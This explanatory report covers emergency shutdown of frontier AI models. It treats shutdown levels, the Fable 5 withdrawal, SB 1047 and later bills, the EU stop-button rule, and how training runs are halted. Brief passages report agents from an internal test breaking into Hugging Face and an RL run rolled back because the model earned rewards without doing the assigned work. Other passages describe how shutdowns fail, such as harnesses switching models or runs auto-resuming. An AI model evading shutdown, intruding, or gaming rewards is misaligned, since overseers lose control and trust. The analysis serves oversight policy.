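# Emergency shutdown of frontier AI models and data centers: what must be built in advance, how it is tested and where it fails

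## What can be shut down, and why the means must exist in advance

Emergency shutdown of an AI model means quickly halting its training or use because continuing looks more dangerous than stopping. The debate mostly concerns frontier models, the most capable of their time, which laws usually define by the computing power or money used to train them. A shutdown capability, popularly called a "kill switch", is the set of technical and organizational means, prepared in advance, for stopping such a model promptly. California's legislature tried to require one in SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, and members of Congress took up the idea in several bills in 2026.

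A frontier model in commercial use consists of files, machines, accounts and contracts that several companies control between them. Anyone who wants to stop the model has to know which of these to act on.

### One model, several clouds

To train a model, a developer runs huge amounts of text and other data through a program on thousands of specialized chips. The program gradually adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, to improve its outputs. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy of the model, as the law professor Alan Rozenshtein explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). A large training run can last for months and hardware breaks along the way, so developers regularly save their progress in copies called checkpoints. A run that stops can resume from the latest one.

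Inference is running a trained model to produce outputs. Customers usually reach a frontier model over the internet, through an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send requests and receive answers. The model's weights stay on the servers, many of which belong to compute providers, companies that run data centers and rent out the chips.

An agent is a model that acts over many steps with tools, accounts and network access. In *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machines, Perez (2026) distinguishes agents from chatbots by their direct access to tools, which lets an agent delete a file when a chatbot could only describe how to do it. The harness is the software around the model that passes it instructions and carries out its tool calls.

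Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, 2026, shows how widely one set of weights can be deployed. Anthropic offered the model in its own chat and coding products and through its API. The same day, AWS (2026) announced that the model was available through Amazon Bedrock, which is Amazon's own service, and through Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic operates. Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry also offered it. Anthropic provided Claude Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cyber-defense partners.

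Three days after the release, Anthropic had to withdraw both products. The US government had ordered it to bar foreign nationals, and according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everybody. Anthropic could do this itself on its own platform, but it needed Amazon to do it on Bedrock. In a status notice reproduced in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), AWS told its customers that Anthropic had "asked us to revoke access" for all users in all regions.

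### Five levels of shutdown

The smallest target is one account or one agent. The company that issued an account can suspend it, and the business that runs an agent can stop its process and withdraw the keys and passwords the agent uses to reach other systems. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a product sold by Salesforce's MuleSoft that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs.

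Stopping one agent leaves the model running for everyone else, and work the agent started earlier may also continue. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* gives the example of an agent that has already sent a payment instruction to another system. Stopping the agent may not cancel the payment. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes a similar problem inside the harness, on a scale of seconds, where a stop command races against running tools, retries, approval requests and helper agents. If the harness looks for a stop command only once per step, a tool can still start after the command is sent. Looking for one before every tool start and every new request closes that gap but requires more checks. Even so, the engineers saw one stop test of their own harness fail once in ten runs, and they never found the cause.

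Cutting an agent off from its model may not stop it either. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, points out in *AI 'kill switch' could shut internet* that a harness can switch to another company's model if its first connection fails. He concludes that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee a stop. That seems too strong for an agent on its operator's own machines, where the operator can close the harness and revoke its keys, but it is more plausible for a harness running on computers that nobody has identified.

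A developer can also disable one feature and leave the rest of the model in service. Fable 5 had classifiers, smaller automated systems that inspect requests and outputs, which blocked the model's response when they detected a potentially harmful cybersecurity task. Whoever runs the serving software has this control. The capability remains in the weights, though, as shown by Mythos 5, which was the same model without those classifiers.

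Most people probably picture an emergency shutdown as withdrawing a whole model. *Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of controls on running models, lists four procedures that a serving platform should document: limiting the rate of requests, suspending a customer, retiring a model version, and terminating the platform in a catastrophe. Four vendors offer this in part. The retirement procedure relies on a published timeline with notice to customers, which suits routine product changes better than an emergency. Each platform also has its own switch, so fully withdrawing a model requires a separate action on each one. Other models keep running, and the withdrawn model's weights still exist.

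Stopping a model that is still in training means stopping the cluster, the group of linked chips that it trains on. The developer's engineers can halt the run by command, and the compute provider can cut off the machines. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) suggests that developers who rent large amounts of computing keep big runs in specific data centers and set up a direct line to the cloud operator, who can then shut down the hardware immediately on request. This works because the hardware is kept together. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) warns that there might be no obvious point at which to intervene if many owners trained a model jointly over a peer-to-peer network. Checkpoints saved elsewhere survive a cluster shutdown, as do any copies that serve customers from other machines.

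At the level of a building, the operator can cut the power or the network connection. *AI 'kill switch' could shut internet* quotes Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organization RAND, as saying that this "could be trivially easy". He was describing the act of disconnection, not its effect on a model. In October 2026 an external power disruption hit a data center that hosts one zone of Google's cloud region in the UK. Google Cloud (2026) reported that workloads in that zone became unavailable and then failed over to unaffected zones and to other regions. Google took a little over six hours to resolve the main impact. Customers pay cloud companies for this resilience, but it also makes it harder to stop a model by cutting power to one site. A power cut also stops every other tenant's work in the building and leaves the data on the disks.

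### Stopping a model does not delete it

None of these actions erases the weights. Anthropic brought Fable 5 back on July 1, nineteen days after withdrawing it, with a new classifier in front of the same model. Mythos 5 had returned a little earlier for a set of US organizations, which the government approved on June 26. For a few days, only those organizations could use the model.

Deletion is a separate and much more drastic step. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of developers' published safety policies, quotes one policy under which the company may roll back to an earlier version or discontinue the model's availability, and "as a last resort" may consider removing the model from the market altogether or deleting it. A developer that deletes its weights has to pay for the training again if the alarm turns out to be false, and it may destroy evidence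 that investigators need. It also deletes only its own copies. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile* notes that once weights have leaked or the developer has published them, the developer can no longer shut down the systems that other people build with them.

A shutdown can be reversed, so it can be reasonable to order one on incomplete evidence. But it also leaves the model intact, so the danger remains if someone restarts the model or steals it.

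Cutting off customers does not stop the developer from using a model. Developers run models for research and testing before releasing them. The agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 came from an internal OpenAI test, so there was no customer account to suspend. The June 12 order also covered Anthropic's foreign-national employees, but its terms allowed American staff to continue using the model. Rozenshtein observes that barring foreign staff from the weights might lock out some of the researchers who would have to fix the problem. A requirement to "suspend access" must therefore specify whose access to suspend and whether a repair team keeps any.

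### Ability, decision and legal power

People who argue about a kill switch are often arguing about different things. The ability to stop is technical and organizational, and it requires a working command, a person with permission to give it, and a way to reach every copy of the model. The decision to stop is a judgment based on evidence. The legal power to compel a stop is the authority of a government or court to make an unwilling company comply.

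Anthropic could have shut down the models at any time on June 12, but more than four hours passed between the government's request and its legal order, and nearly five more before the API closed. According to an Anthropic source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), the government phoned at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down. Anthropic declined. Its officials thought the reported flaw, a way around Fable 5's safeguards, was minor and that other public models could do the same. At 5:21 p.m. a letter from the Commerce Department turned the request into an export-control order. Anthropic complied but objected, arguing in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government should have such a power only under a transparent process set by statute. Willison (2026), a programmer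 whose script queried the model about once a minute, logged the first refusal at 9:59 p.m.

Rozenshtein thinks the order most likely rested on export regulations for sensitive goods and technology, and says the government had never before enforced them to control access to an AI model. Perez finds no American law specific to AI that lets an authority stop a running system.

People can also fail to shut something down when nobody disputes their authority to do it. Perez recounts an accident at a subway station near Boston in February 2026, in which a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, though any of them could have pressed the clearly marked stop button beside them. A transit employee then stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later.

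To see which part is usually missing, Perez had two language models from different laboratories independently code some 1,400 reported incidents of harm from AI. In about 80 percent of the 1,213 cases he kept, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but didn't happen, what was missing depended on the type of harm. With deepfakes, fraud and biased scoring, somebody could usually intervene but lacked clear authority to do so. With vehicles, robots and agents, the technical capacity to stop them was mostly missing. Few of these cases probably resembled an emergency at a frontier developer, so the percentages are weak evidence about one. The split is still useful to legislators, because giving an agency the power to stop a system doesn't help if nobody has the technical means to do it.

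It is hard to judge from outside how well frontier developers can already shut down their models. The Indian Express' *AI kill switch* (2026) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the BBC that most labs have ways to do so and that lawmakers may need to make them mandatory. Perez reports that no frontier developer's published framework provides for halting a model that is already running. Both may be right, since a company can have a shutdown mechanism without having promised to keep or test it.

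### Why nobody can improvise the ability

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 within hours because it cut off everyone. To cut off only the people covered by the order, it would have needed a nationality check, which it did not have. To block only the reported technique, it had to train a new classifier, which it could not announce until June 30. Anthropic says the classifier stops the technique in more than 99 percent of cases. These narrower measures would have spared most users, but neither existed on the evening they were needed.

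Even the crude stop depended on earlier work. Somebody at Anthropic had to know whom to contact at Amazon on a Friday night, and the person who answered had to have the authority to disable a product in every region. Without such arrangements, people lose time finding the contact, obtaining permission and working out whether the command does what its name implies. Setting them up properly takes weeks or months of work on contracts, staff rotas and rehearsals, but a fault can spread in seconds. In June 2025 a defective policy change spread through Google Cloud's systems worldwide that quickly, according to Google's report, reproduced in Ventrata (2025). The bug was an ordinary one, and on-call specialists were working on it within two minutes and knew the cause within ten, yet the "red button" to disable the faulty path was ready to roll out only after about 25 minutes. The new code had no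 feature flag, a setting that lets engineers turn code on or off without replacing it, according to a passage quoted in Willison (2025).

Some of the preparation has to go into the design. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises organizations to settle before deployment who owns an agent, who approves its access, who monitors it and who can stop it. The magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* covers later guidance, which recommends running the agents, their supporting infrastructure and the inference service separately where possible. An operator can then cut the link between an agent and its model without taking down everything else. This separation has to be in place beforehand, because operators can't, during an incident, separate systems that share machines and credentials.

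Customers also need time to prepare. A company that has built its work around one model needs a substitute it has already tried, and a prior agreement on whether the vendor or the company's own technology chief may shut the model off. IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated* raises the question of who should have that authority but doesn't answer it. Without a substitute, a shutdown would do more damage, and the people who have to decide on one will probably wait longer.

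Shutting down a model also requires knowing where all its copies are. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point said in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* that with AI spread across phones, laptops and data centers "you'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down". A frontier developer has an easier task, since its weights should be in a limited number of places that it chose. But it must already have a current list of those places that covers test servers and old checkpoints.

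## What the law would require developers to be able to shut down

A law requiring developers to keep such a list, and a working switch for every place on it, must specify which models and copies it covers, when the duty begins, and the penalty for violating it. California's SB 1047 is the most detailed attempt. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, the legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), is still useful for comparison because later proposals kept some of its clauses and dropped others.

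### Which models, and from when

The duty applied to "covered models". A new model was covered if its training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) and the computing cost more than $100 million. A model made by fine-tuning an existing one (training it further on additional data) was covered if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Developers estimated the cost themselves, using average cloud prices at the start of training. From 2027 a state agency could change the operation thresholds by regulation, but the dollar thresholds were adjusted only for inflation.

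A model had to meet both the computing and cost thresholds to be covered, so falling chip prices could have taken models out of the law without making them any safer. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection anticipated this in its analysis *SB 1047* (2024) and thought the legislature might one day have to revise the cost figure. The committee also estimated that the most advanced models of June 2024 had used roughly a tenth of 10^26 operations, so the bill would have covered no models at first.

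The shutdown duty took up one line, which required a developer to "implement the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" before beginning to train a covered model. It set no time limit for "promptly", but it was strict about when the capability had to be in place. Because the model doesn't exist before training, a developer could comply only by preparing to stop machines, jobs and accounts, which it could do without knowing what the model would be capable of. Read literally, the same wording exempted any model whose training had begun before the law took effect.

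### What "full shutdown" meant

A full shutdown meant stopping the training of a covered model and the operation of all covered models and "covered model derivatives" that the developer controlled. Derivatives included unmodified copies, copies altered after training by means other than fine-tuning, copies combined with other software, and some fine-tuned copies. A developer would therefore have needed to be able to turn off its test servers and its researchers' own copies as well as the chat product and the API.

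The definition covered only operation, so a developer that stopped every copy but kept the weights on a disk would have carried out a full shutdown. The developer could have started the model again the next day unless another part of the bill forbade it.

The shutdown requirement in SB 1047 is hard to interpret mostly because the bill does not define "controlled". For example, it is unclear whether Anthropic controlled the copy of Fable 5 on Bedrock, which it had to ask Amazon to withdraw. A prosecutor would say it did, since a request was enough to bring the model down. Anthropic's lawyers could answer that Amazon both ran the service and closed it. Under SB 1047, a careful developer would have secured the right to an immediate stop in its cloud contracts, because otherwise it might have learned in court that it had a duty it could not perform alone.

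### Written conditions and critical infrastructure

SB 1047 also required a written safety and security protocol that described in detail the conditions under which the developer would carry out a full shutdown. Senior staff had to make sure the company followed it. The developer had to publish a redacted copy and show the attorney general the full one on request. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year.

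Developers set their own conditions for a shutdown. A company could have written that it would shut down only after confirmed mass casualties, and nothing in the shutdown clause forbade that. The pressure to set stricter conditions came from the courts, which could consider whether a developer's protocol was worse than those of developers with comparably powerful models when deciding whether it had taken reasonable care. That is a weak standard if every developer's protocol is vague. Still, employees can cite a published condition when they think the company should shut down, and investigators can compare it with what the company did.

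The developer had to "take into account, as appropriate" the risk that a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure, meaning systems whose failure would seriously damage security, the economy, public health or safety in the state. This duty applied when the developer used the shutdown capability, and it did not excuse any developer from building one. Nor did it require the developer to warn a hospital or a utility, or to help it find a substitute. To comply in good faith, however, a developer would have needed to know in advance which customers ran such systems, which would take considerable work for a company that sells through several clouds.

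The bill did not explicitly require developers to test their shutdown capability. They had to re-evaluate their capabilities and procedures every year, and an auditor might reasonably have asked for a demonstration, but a company could have argued that a review of documents was enough.

### The duty on whoever runs the machines

The bill gave compute providers a separate shutdown duty. It covered anyone operating a computing cluster whose machines were connected by networking of more than 100 gigabits per second, had a combined theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second, and could be used to train AI. The smallest such cluster would need about twelve days to perform 10^26 operations at its theoretical maximum, a speed no real run sustains.

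When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator had to identify the customer, assess whether it intended to train one, and keep records for seven years. The operator also had to be able to promptly and completely shut down all the computing on which that customer was training or running its models. Unlike the developer's duty, this covered all of the customer's models, including small ones. But the operator did not have to set out in writing when it would carry out a shutdown, or consider critical infrastructure before doing so, as the developer did.

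With the two duties together, the company that owns the machines can stop a run if the developer cannot or will not. However, SB 1047 did not require the operator to shut down a run in any particular situation, and the penalties suggest that legislators saw the operator's role as secondary. An operator faced at most $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones, with a ceiling of $10 million for related violations. A developer whose violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety faced up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, and up to 30 percent for a later violation. For a model just above the threshold, those shares come to $10 million and $30 million.

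If a developer had no shutdown capability but nothing had gone wrong, those percentages would not have applied, though the attorney general could still have asked a court for an injunction.

### From every copy to the developer's copies

The phrase "controlled by a developer" was a late addition to the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). In the version that Wiener introduced in February, a full shutdown meant that the model and all its copies and derivatives ceased to operate on all computers and storage devices "within custody, control, or possession of a person". The bill defined "person" as nearly any individual or private organization. A developer that published its weights could therefore have read the clause as requiring it to be able to shut down copies on other people's computers, and people who build on open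 models did read it that way. The mention of storage devices also left unclear whether a developer would have to erase stored copies, since a file on a disk does not operate.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on April 2, described the requirement as "a full shutdown or a 'kill switch'". By June 5, an amended text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) had replaced "a person" with the original developer and the operators of computing clusters. It also added an exception for models obtained under a standard public license that anyone can accept, not one granted at the licensor's discretion or negotiated separately.

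In an opposition letter that the Assembly committee quoted, the California Chamber of Commerce called the exception "unnecessarily difficult to interpret" and insufficient, and argued that developers might be liable for downstream uses they could not control. The committee then rewrote the definition for its June 18 hearing to cover only derivatives that a developer controls. It explained that developers could now build the shutdown capability into the hardware that trains or runs a model, and that downloaded models would not contain "an immutable kill switch."

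The June wording still had two flaws. It defined a full shutdown as stopping "any" of the three listed items, so a company could have claimed to comply if it could stop only one. The limit to controlled copies also applied only to derivatives, not to the covered model itself. The August text changed "any" to "all" and extended the limit to the covered model.

This answered the open-source objection to the shutdown requirement, though the bill still separately banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. After the change, publishing a model's weights also reduced the developer's shutdown duty, because copies on other people's machines no longer counted.

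The February text included the phrase "any computer or storage device remotely provided by agreement", which would have settled most or all of the question about Bedrock. The drafters could have kept those words while limiting the duty to the developer's copies. Instead they removed them and relied on the word "controlled" both to limit the duty and to address rented machines.

The shutdown duty came to cover more models, even as it reached fewer copies. At first it applied only until the developer could make a "positive safety determination", a finding that it could reasonably exclude hazardous capabilities in the model. Later drafts called a similar mechanism a limited duty exemption. The Chamber complained that developers had to make this determination before training, although they had to train the model to test it. The committee agreed that this was confusing and saw little sense in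 exempting some very large models from a bill that treated size as the sign of danger, so it abolished the exemption. From then on every covered model needed a shutdown capability, however harmless its developer believed it to be. The same amendments softened the condition for using it. In February the protocol had to describe conditions that "would require" a full shutdown, while the later text referred to conditions under which a developer "would enact" one.

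### The veto, and a disclosure in place of a duty

*SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of Wiener's next bill, quotes Newsom's veto message at length. Newsom mainly objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models. He feared this would give people "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might prove as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting, and he wanted rules based on empirical analysis of how AI systems develop. He accepted that California might have to act alone. In the quoted passages, he does not object to the shutdown duty itself.

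Newsom's point about size is fair, but it is a reason to extend the duty to smaller models, not to exempt large ones. His point about deployment fits a shutdown duty less well, because somebody may need to stop a training run before the model is deployed anywhere. A law based only on where customers use a model would also not have covered the internal test behind the Hugging Face attack.

SB 53 was a transparency bill. It would require developers of the largest models to publish a safety protocol but would not set the standard the protocol had to meet. In July 2025 Wiener agreed to an amendment under which a developer would state in the protocol whether it could perform a full shutdown of models still under its control in a critical incident. The committee called this "a disclosure requirement only", so a developer could have answered no and still complied. The committee also added a revenue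 floor of $100 million a year to the existing threshold of 10^26 operations.

Even from a yes or no answer, outsiders would have learned something that is hard to find out now, since Perez found that no frontier developer's published framework provides for halting a running model. However, the line does not seem to be in the act that Newsom signed in September 2025. The act requires large developers to publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, but its list of required topics has no separate entry for the ability to shut a model down.

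### The federal bill of 2026

Representative Ted Lieu of California proposed the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. It would direct the secretary of homeland security, acting through the director of the department's cybersecurity agency, to write a rule requiring certain companies to maintain "a technical capability" to stop their systems. The secretary could also order a company to use that capability after a serious incident. The bill had not become law by early October 2026.

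| | SB 1047, final text (August 2024) | AI Kill Switch Act, draft (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | Any person or private organization that trains a covered model; cluster operators have a parallel duty | A company that runs a covered system or builds on one, offers it to others through an API or hosted service, and with its affiliates earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year |
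| Which models | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million; lower figures for fine-tuning | Computing worth more than $100 million; no operation count |
| Which actions must be possible | Stop training, the model and all derivatives that the developer controls | Stop inference; end user access; suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use; shut the system down |
| Is training named? | Yes | No |
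| Written conditions for a shutdown | Yes, published with redactions | None |
| Critical infrastructure | The developer weighs the risk when it shuts down | The secretary weighs the risk when writing the rule |
| Deadlines | Capability in place before training begins; incident reports within 72 hours | Rule within 90 days of enactment, then every year; incident reports within 15 days |
| Maximum penalties for lacking the capability | 10 percent of training compute cost, then 30 percent, if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat | $2 million for each day of violation |

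The largest difference is that the word "training" is missing. A developer could probably satisfy the federal duty without a prepared way to halt its next model in training. The draft defines the technology as a system that somebody "developed" with computing worth more than $100 million, which suggests a finished product, and the first three of the four actions concern inference and users. A company might say that the fourth, "shut down such technology", includes stopping a training run.

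In other respects Lieu's draft is more practical. It requires the ability to stop one account, one user or one pattern of use, while SB 1047 required only the ability to shut down fully. The secretary must also consider requiring milder steps, such as slowing the model down, disabling a feature or moving customers to an earlier version. Stopping a "use pattern" may be the hardest of these requirements to meet, because no company can prepare a filter for a technique it hasn't seen, as Anthropic found with Fable 5. A sensible rule would require developers to have a pipeline for building and deploying such filters, along with a crude fallback for the days until one is ready.

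The draft covers only technical means. It does not require a named person with authority to order a shutdown, a contact at each cloud company, or a written account of when the company would act. SB 1047 required the written account and made senior staff responsible for it. Under the federal timetable, the secretary must issue the binding rule within 90 days but has 180 days to publish voluntary standards for how to shut a system down, so companies might have to build the capability before those standards are published.

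The penalties would apply sooner than California's, since no one has to be harmed first. After five days at the maximum rate, a company would owe $10 million, which equals SB 1047's maximum penalty for a first violation involving a $100 million model. A separate clause weakens the penalties, because a technical defect doesn't count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This is sensible for faults found in drills, because it gives engineers a reason to look for them. But the clause doesn't distinguish drills from emergencies, so a company whose switch failed in an emergency could try to rely on it too.

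### Europe's stop button

The European Union's AI Act bases its requirement on the setting in which people use a system, the approach Newsom preferred. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. This includes enabling the person assigned to oversee a system, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to intervene in its operation or bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure.

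Whether a system is high-risk under the act depends mainly on its use. The category covers systems for purposes such as selecting job applicants, assessing creditworthiness or helping to run critical infrastructure, as well as certain safety components of products. A frontier model doesn't qualify merely by being powerful, though a hiring tool built on it can. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties under the act, which don't include a stop button requirement. The strictest of these duties apply by default from 10^25 training operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

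Article 14 gives an overseer at a company the means to stop the system they are using. Pressing the button would leave the same model running for everyone else and would not affect training. The rule does include an idea that both American bills lack, which is that a system should stop in a safe state. Stopping a system that controls a pump or a vehicle halfway through an action can be dangerous, so the designer has to decide beforehand what condition the equipment should end up in. Model developers face a similar problem with agents that move money or change files. SB 1047 touched on it only through its clause on critical infrastructure, and the AI Kill Switch Act does so through the backup systems that the secretary must consider.

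### Three hard cases

SB 1047 would have covered a laboratory that raised several billion dollars and trained a frontier model but sold nothing. Coverage would have begun before training did, because the bill defined a developer as whoever performed the training. Lieu's draft would not cover the same laboratory, since it has no outside users or revenue, and neither would the amended SB 53, which sets a revenue floor. The gap in Lieu's federal draft might not be permanent, because the secretary must update the definitions by rule within 90 days and, in doing so, must consider the need to cover companies whose work could advance AI capabilities in national security.

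A revenue test keeps out universities and small firms, but a threshold of $100 million in computing costs already excludes nearly all of them. Adding a threshold of $500 million in sales mostly exempts companies that can afford to train a frontier model but haven't started selling it, and companies whose sales have only recently risen sharply, because the test uses revenue from the previous calendar year. Lieu's draft separately exempts systems used only for personal, academic or non-commercial purposes. SB 1047 doesn't cover government laboratories because its definition of a person includes only nongovernmental bodies.

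The second company sells a model but keeps a more powerful one for its own staff. SB 1047 covered the internal model because the duty depended on training and control, not on having customers. For a model never put to commercial or public use, the bill only reduced the paperwork, by not requiring the company to repeat its signed statement of compliance each year. Lieu's draft is less clear. The company qualifies because of its public product, and it must then be able to stop inference of "a covered technology" of its own, which could include the internal model. But the definition of a covered company refers to making "such technology" available to others, so the company's lawyers could argue that the duty applies only to the technology it offers. Adding the words "whether or not the entity makes it available to third parties" would close the gap.

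The third case is a customer's fine-tuned copy, where SB 1047 had a defect that looks accidental. In June 2024 the definition of a derivative included any copy fine-tuned with up to 3 × 10^25 operations, with no minimum cost. By August the same clause covered such a copy only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million, which excluded cheaper copies altogether. The $10 million floor made sense in the other half of the definition, where it kept small firms that adapt a model from becoming "developers" with duties of their own.

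Nearly all customers' copies cost little to make. By the Assembly committee's reading of OpenAI's guidance, fine-tuning begins to change a model's behavior at roughly 200,000 tokens (fragments of text). The committee compared that with the 13 trillion tokens in a leaked and possibly unreliable estimate of GPT-4's training, which is 65 million times as many. Read literally, the final bill would have let a developer switch off its own model and leave thousands of customized versions running on its own servers. A court might have applied the shutdown requirement to those versions by treating each as a copy "combined with other software", or as a covered model in its own right because more than 10^26 operations had gone into it. A better draft would define a derivative as any copy, however modified, and put the cost floor only in the definition of a developer.

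Lieu's draft does better when the copy runs on the developer's servers, because the customized system was still built with more than $100 million of computing, and the company that operates it would have to be able to stop it. The draft also covers some businesses that SB 1047 did not. A cloud company or software firm that offers a frontier model through its own service, and earns enough from it, would need its own shutdown switch, whoever trained the model. If the customer has moved its copy to its own machines and earns less than $500 million from it, neither text requires anyone to be able to stop it, unless, under SB 1047, the original developer still controls the copy or the customer has rented a large enough cluster.

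## Halting a training run

Of the two American texts, only SB 1047 explicitly required developers to be able to stop training. Stopping a run is usually simpler than withdrawing a model from customers, because the developer started the run and, unless it has spread the work over several sites, all the chips are in one cluster controlled by one program. The harder questions are what the model is doing when the order to stop arrives, and who pays for the weeks that follow.

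### From the command to the locked checkpoint

That program is the job scheduler, which assigns machines to the work that people submit. A run on tens of thousands of chips is a job with thousands of processes, called workers, that each control one or a few chips. To stop the run, an engineer sends the scheduler a cancel command. The scheduler then sends a termination signal to every worker, and the training program can respond to this signal before it exits. If a worker is still running after a grace period, the scheduler sends a second signal that no program can postpone, and the operating system ends the process.

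In a clean stop, the workers use the grace period to save a checkpoint. They wait for each other at the end of every training step, so they finish the current step before writing their parts of the checkpoint to shared storage. The checkpoint holds the weights, the run's position in the data and some running averages that training needs, and it is usable only once every worker has finished writing. Slurm and Kubernetes, two widely used schedulers, give a job 30 seconds by default before killing it. A large model can take minutes to save, so unless an engineer has lengthened the grace period, the run may be killed with its checkpoint incomplete and have to restart from the previous one.

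An immediate kill skips the first signal. The workers stop within seconds, and the run loses everything since its last complete checkpoint.

Killing the processes in a large training run may not stop it. Hardware fails so often at that scale that developers set up runs to recover automatically, and the recovery software can treat a killed process as a hardware failure, load the latest checkpoint and resume training. An emergency command therefore has to cancel the job itself, turn off automatic recovery and prevent anyone from resubmitting the job.

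Once the workers have exited, the scheduler marks the machines as free and gives them to the next job in the queue, which could be another run of the same model. Routine cleaning may also wipe temporary disks, along with any logs that nobody has copied. After an emergency, the operator should keep the machines from being reassigned or wiped until investigators have what they need.

Staff then make the checkpoints and logs read-only, suspend routine deletion of older checkpoints, and disable the accounts that the run used, so that nobody can load the weights without new permission.

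### What a sudden stop costs

How much work a kill destroys depends on how often the run saves. Suppose that a save interrupts training for S minutes, that the run fails every M minutes on average, and that engineers save every T minutes. Saving takes up a share S/T of the time. A failure can come at any point between two saves, so it destroys half an interval on average, as *GoCkpt* (2025) sets out, and this repeated work takes up a share T/2M. The total is smallest when the two shares are equal, which happens at

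T = √(2 × S × M)

This is the Young/Daly formula. The team that trained Ling-1T, a trillion-weight model, derived the same result in *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) and saved a checkpoint every 48 minutes.

If saving a checkpoint takes two minutes and the run fails every three hours on average, the best interval between checkpoints is about 27 minutes. An emergency can come at any point in that interval, so killing the run immediately would lose about 13 minutes of work on average. If the run uses 100,000 chips that cost $3 an hour each, the lost work is worth about $67,000. Leaving the same chips idle for two weeks would cost about $100 million, or 1,500 times as much.

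Three hours between failures is probably optimistic for a cluster of that size. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports a failure every 56 hours while training a model on 504 chips. *SPARe* (2026), a study of runs on more than 100,000 chips, reports that the time between failures shrinks in proportion to the number of chips. If so, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have a failure about every 17 minutes. With two-minute saves, such a run would spend about half its time saving and repeating work, so the developer would have to save faster. One common method, which *Optimizing Effective Training Time for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2026) describes, is to write the checkpoint to storage while training continues. If each save interrupted the run for only 18 seconds, as on the 504 chips, the best interval between saves would be about three minutes and a kill would destroy some $8,000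 of work. At Ling-1T's interval it would destroy about $120,000, still a small sum for a company that rents 100,000 chips.

The engineers with the 504 chips also found that the 23 runs that ended abnormally lost an average of just under an hour of work. Operators who stopped a run shortly after a save lost only three to six minutes, while unexpected failures in the middle of an interval lost two to three hours. An operator who has time to choose the moment can therefore stop with little loss. One who doesn't should kill the run, because the few minutes of work that a clean stop saves are worth less than the $300,000 that one idle hour of the cluster costs.

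The idle weeks are more likely to make people hesitate. The $100 million is an upper estimate, since a developer can use the chips for other work while the run is paused. The main loss is then the delay, which is harder to put a dollar figure on and which competing companies may fear more.

### Pretraining and reinforcement learning

During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next fragment of text in a very large collection. It gives no commands to other systems at this stage, so a few more minutes of training will rarely do harm, and a clean stop is usually the right choice. But if an intruder is copying the weights, staff should first cut the cluster's network connection.

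In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks and the training rewards success. Many of the tasks involve running code or using tools in practice environments. In a large RL run, many copies of the model typically work on tasks on some machines while other machines update the weights. If operators kill only the update process, the copies can keep acting until they finish their tasks or someone stops them. The safest order is to cut off the tools and the network first, then kill the copies, and then shut down the machines that hold the weights. Those machines can still stop cleanly because by then nothing in the run can act on the outside world.

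RL also allows partial stops. A run draws on many environments at once, so the developer can remove suspect ones and continue with the rest. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that in April the company froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. It flagged more than a tenth of them for faults such as broken tasks and reinstated them only after repairs.

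The latest checkpoint may be the wrong one to resume from, because every checkpoint saved after a model learns a bad behavior will contain it. In February, Anthropic rolled an RL run for Mythos Preview back three days after seeing signs that the model was earning rewards without doing the assigned work. Three days on the 100,000 chips assumed above would cost about $22 million, though an RL run may use far fewer chips. Rolling back also requires having kept an old enough checkpoint. A run that saves every 27 minutes writes about 160 checkpoints in three days, and few teams keep them all, so developers have to decide in advance which ones to keep.

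### The halts of 2026

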